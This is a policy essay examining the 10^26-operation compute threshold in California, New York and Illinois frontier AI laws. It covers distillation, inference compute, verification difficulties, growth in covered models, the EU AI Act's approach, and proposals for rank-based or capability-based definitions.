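The legal meaning of "frontier" differs from the ordinary one. In a May 2026 memo for Third Way, Sexton listed seven frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Sexton chose them by how advanced they were, and at least one of them, DeepSeek's V4, would probably not qualify under the state laws.

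### Who has published a framework

Anthropic effectively accepted that SB 53 applies to it when it published a framework for the law in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. This is better evidence than any outside estimate of its compute. For other developers, having a safety framework doesn't alone show that the company thinks it has crossed 10^26. Twenty companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several had published frameworks before any state required one.

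California keeps no register of covered companies, so there is no official list of which have complied. No developer appears to have published a list of its models above the threshold either. SB 53 doesn't require one, and the report on a new model doesn't have to state its training compute. Companies that publish a model card for every major release don't have to indicate which cards the law required. This is convenient for them and means that some models the law doesn't cover also get some public documentation, but it makes it much harder to determine what the 10^26 threshold does in practice.

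### More capability from less compute

Critics have argued since 2023 that better algorithms make a fixed threshold obsolete, and by late 2026 there is good evidence for this. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities, matching the score the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If GLM-5.3 was trained with less than 10^26 operations, none of the three state laws imposes duties for it, even though its hacking ability was recently frontier-level. Anyone can also download it and remove its safeguards.

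Defenders of the threshold can reply, as they can for SB 1047's cost condition, that new dangerous capabilities should appear first in the largest models, which gives lawmakers some time before smaller ones catch up. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, as assumed in earlier examples, a capability that first took 1.3 × 10^27 operations will take only 10^26 after about three years and eight months.

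GLM-5.3's lag of six or seven months suggests that lawmakers would have much less time than that. Distillation may explain part of the difference, since a developer that trains on a larger model's answers doesn't have to wait for algorithms to improve. The state laws can give the public an early warning about what smaller models will soon be able to do if the first developer's report is informative, but they do nothing about those models once they arrive.

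Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much here. To cover a model like GLM-5, it would have to be below 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which is lower than the EU's threshold. Even then, a state would struggle to enforce a reporting duty against a company in Beijing.

### Compute spent on answering

Maldonado raises another problem in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The total excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, as the California Report also points out. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall under different rules if one relies more on compute used in training and the other on compute used for each query.

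The state laws address part of this by counting reinforcement learning, the main way models learn to reason at length. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that reinforcement learning for the best models of late 2025 already used compute on the scale of pre-training, so a model could be covered even if its pre-training took little more than half of 10^26 operations.

The threshold still doesn't cover a model trained with, for example, 8 × 10^25 operations whose owner runs it for days on a single problem. A rule about training can't easily cover that case, and counting the operations used to answer questions would create a bigger problem. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how long other people will run it, and the total for a popular chatbot would grow every day with harmless questions. It makes more sense to use capability tests to measure what the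 model can do when someone uses a lot of compute on its answers.

### Checking a number that companies keep secret

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is mainly concerned with whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks, but the criticism applies at least as strongly to the threshold itself, because a company that doesn't think it has crossed the threshold never makes those promises.

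Outsiders have some ways of checking. Epoch AI tracks large data centers from satellite images and permits, and estimates the main developers' total computing capacity. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, all of those chips together could do 10^26 operations in about 41 hours, and a tenth of them could do it in about 17 days.

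This shows that OpenAI could cross the threshold at almost any time, but not which of its models have crossed it, because the company splits its chips between training, experiments and serving customers. Capacity estimates are most useful for ruling companies out, though less so as the largest fleets grow.

The lack of verification hardly matters for the biggest models. A company whose main product took more than ten times the threshold to train would have to lie outright to claim it was below the threshold, and many of its employees would know. Cases near the threshold are harder, because outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more. Nobody outside the developer could tell a run that stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations from one that reached 1.1 × 10^26.

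Companies may have a reason to stop just below the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that thresholds like these create a "regulatory cliff", where a small difference in size brings a large jump in duties. OpenAI gains almost nothing from keeping one more model below the threshold, since it needs a framework anyway. But a company with $600 million in revenue that has never trained a frontier model would go from no duties to the full set, which in Illinois will include a yearly audit. The incentive is therefore strongest for companies that outsiders watch less closely.

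It would help to require developers to disclose the training compute of every model above, for example, 10^25 operations, at least to the regulator and in broad ranges. This would be a modest change, because developers already have to know roughly what the figure is to tell whether the law applies to them.

### When ordinary models cross the line

In 2023, every known model was below the threshold. Nesov projects that the leading models will take about 2 × 10^28 operations to train in 2028, or 200 times the threshold, and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, or 2,200 times the threshold. Computing is also getting cheaper, so a 10^26 model could become an ordinary product.

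Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred, which would put a "compliance tax" on developers of harmless models and make the special rules for frontier models less targeted. Epoch likewise concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

The growing number of models above the threshold is a much less serious problem than the forecast suggests, because the revenue test leaves smaller developers with only the basic duties. If 235 models are above the threshold by 2030, they might belong to a few dozen developers, many of them with less than $500 million in revenue. A large company with twenty such models could use one framework for all of them but would still have to publish a report for each, with summaries of its risk assessments.

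The revenue test can't distinguish large AI developers from other large companies that train a model. Epoch's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations included one from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, at 1.1 × 10^25. If an American oil company used ten times as much compute in 2029 to train a model that answers questions about its own equipment, the company would have the full duties, even though better models might have been in public use for years.

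The threshold also doesn't help regulators tell important reports from unimportant ones. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 models in 2030 come within a factor of ten of that year's largest training run. California's emergency agency and New York's new office would have to find the reports on those models among many more. The number of reports will still be manageable for a few years, and raising the threshold is a simple remedy if it stops being so. But dangerous models below the threshold seem a more urgent problem, and raising it would make that problem worse.

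### Lower thresholds and exceptions in the EU

The European Union deals with both errors by treating its compute threshold as a starting point. According to CSIS, the AI Act has two levels for general-purpose models. At about 10^23 operations, the developer must provide technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10^25, the law presumes the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

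Under Article 51, according to Maldonado, a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This exemption becomes easier to get as the most advanced models improve, so the American oil company in the example could probably get one. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below 10^25 as risky. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that doesn't require a new law. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

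California's Department of Technology, which can only advise the legislature, has no such powers.

The European approach is better designed, but it takes a lot of work. As of June 2025, Epoch had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the research group GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If developers sought exemptions for half of those models, the EU would have to rule on about 50 to 150 technical disputes. A state could reduce the workload by combining the lower threshold with the existing revenue test, so that small developers wouldn't need to seek an exemption.

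### A threshold that follows the largest models

A simpler way to keep the threshold current would be to define the frontier by rank. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute at release. A law could do the same, or cover every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The number of covered models would then stay small no matter how cheap computing became.

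However, a developer can't tell whether it is in the top ten without knowing how much compute its rivals used, which they keep secret. A state agency would have to collect the figures and publish a cutoff each year. The cutoff would also rise quickly. If the largest run took 2 × 10^28 operations in 2028, a law with a cutoff at one tenth of that would exempt everything below 2 × 10^27, including models more capable than any that existed when New York and Illinois passed their laws. That would suit a law meant to watch for new risks, but not one meant to keep control over known risks.

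### A definition based on capability

Maldonado would replace the fixed compute figure with a definition based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to write the definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly. Sexton makes a similar proposal and thinks only the federal government can keep a single national standard current.

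CAISI would be a reasonable choice because it already has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It could also test open-weight models like GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission. This makes it the only proposal that would reliably identify such models, regardless of what a US law could then require of their developers.

Deciding what to measure would be harder. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and in September GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164. Epoch then changed the index's statistical method in November. A law that depended on such a score would need rules for which abilities to count and how to handle changes in method. Whoever wrote those rules would have to consult the companies, which know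 the most about their models but would also have a strong interest in a definition that excludes them.

Timing, the usual objection to capability tests, is less of a problem for the current laws than it was for SB 1047, which imposed duties before training began. SB 53 requires the report on a new model when the developer releases it, and by then test results exist. The developer still needs to know in advance whether it has to run the tests, and a compute threshold could determine that. For instance, every model above 10^25 operations could go through a standard set of tests, with the full duties applying only to those above a certain score. Heim and Koessler recommended essentially this use of compute as a first filter in 2024. It would miss models like GLM-5, unless CAISI could also select models below that threshold for testing.

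### Two reports on implementing the laws

Two long reports from the autumn of 2026 support the general approach of the state laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, in Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026), describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while companies still hold most of the relevant expertise. They name the question of which companies the law should cover as one of the early design choices that will shape California's policy for years. (Cuéllar, a co-author who also co-led the California Report, has since joined Anthropic, and another of the writers now works at the state agency that receives incident reports under SB 53.)

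If the purpose is to gather evidence, false alarms do little harm, so the threshold should probably err on the side of covering too much. This supports lowering the compute figure, at least for incident reports and basic facts about new models. The case for extending the audits and frameworks is weaker because they cost far more.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The 10^26 threshold can fall behind in the same way. The laws let companies revise their safety frameworks whenever their models change, but a legislature has to pass another bill to change the threshold that determines which models those frameworks must cover.
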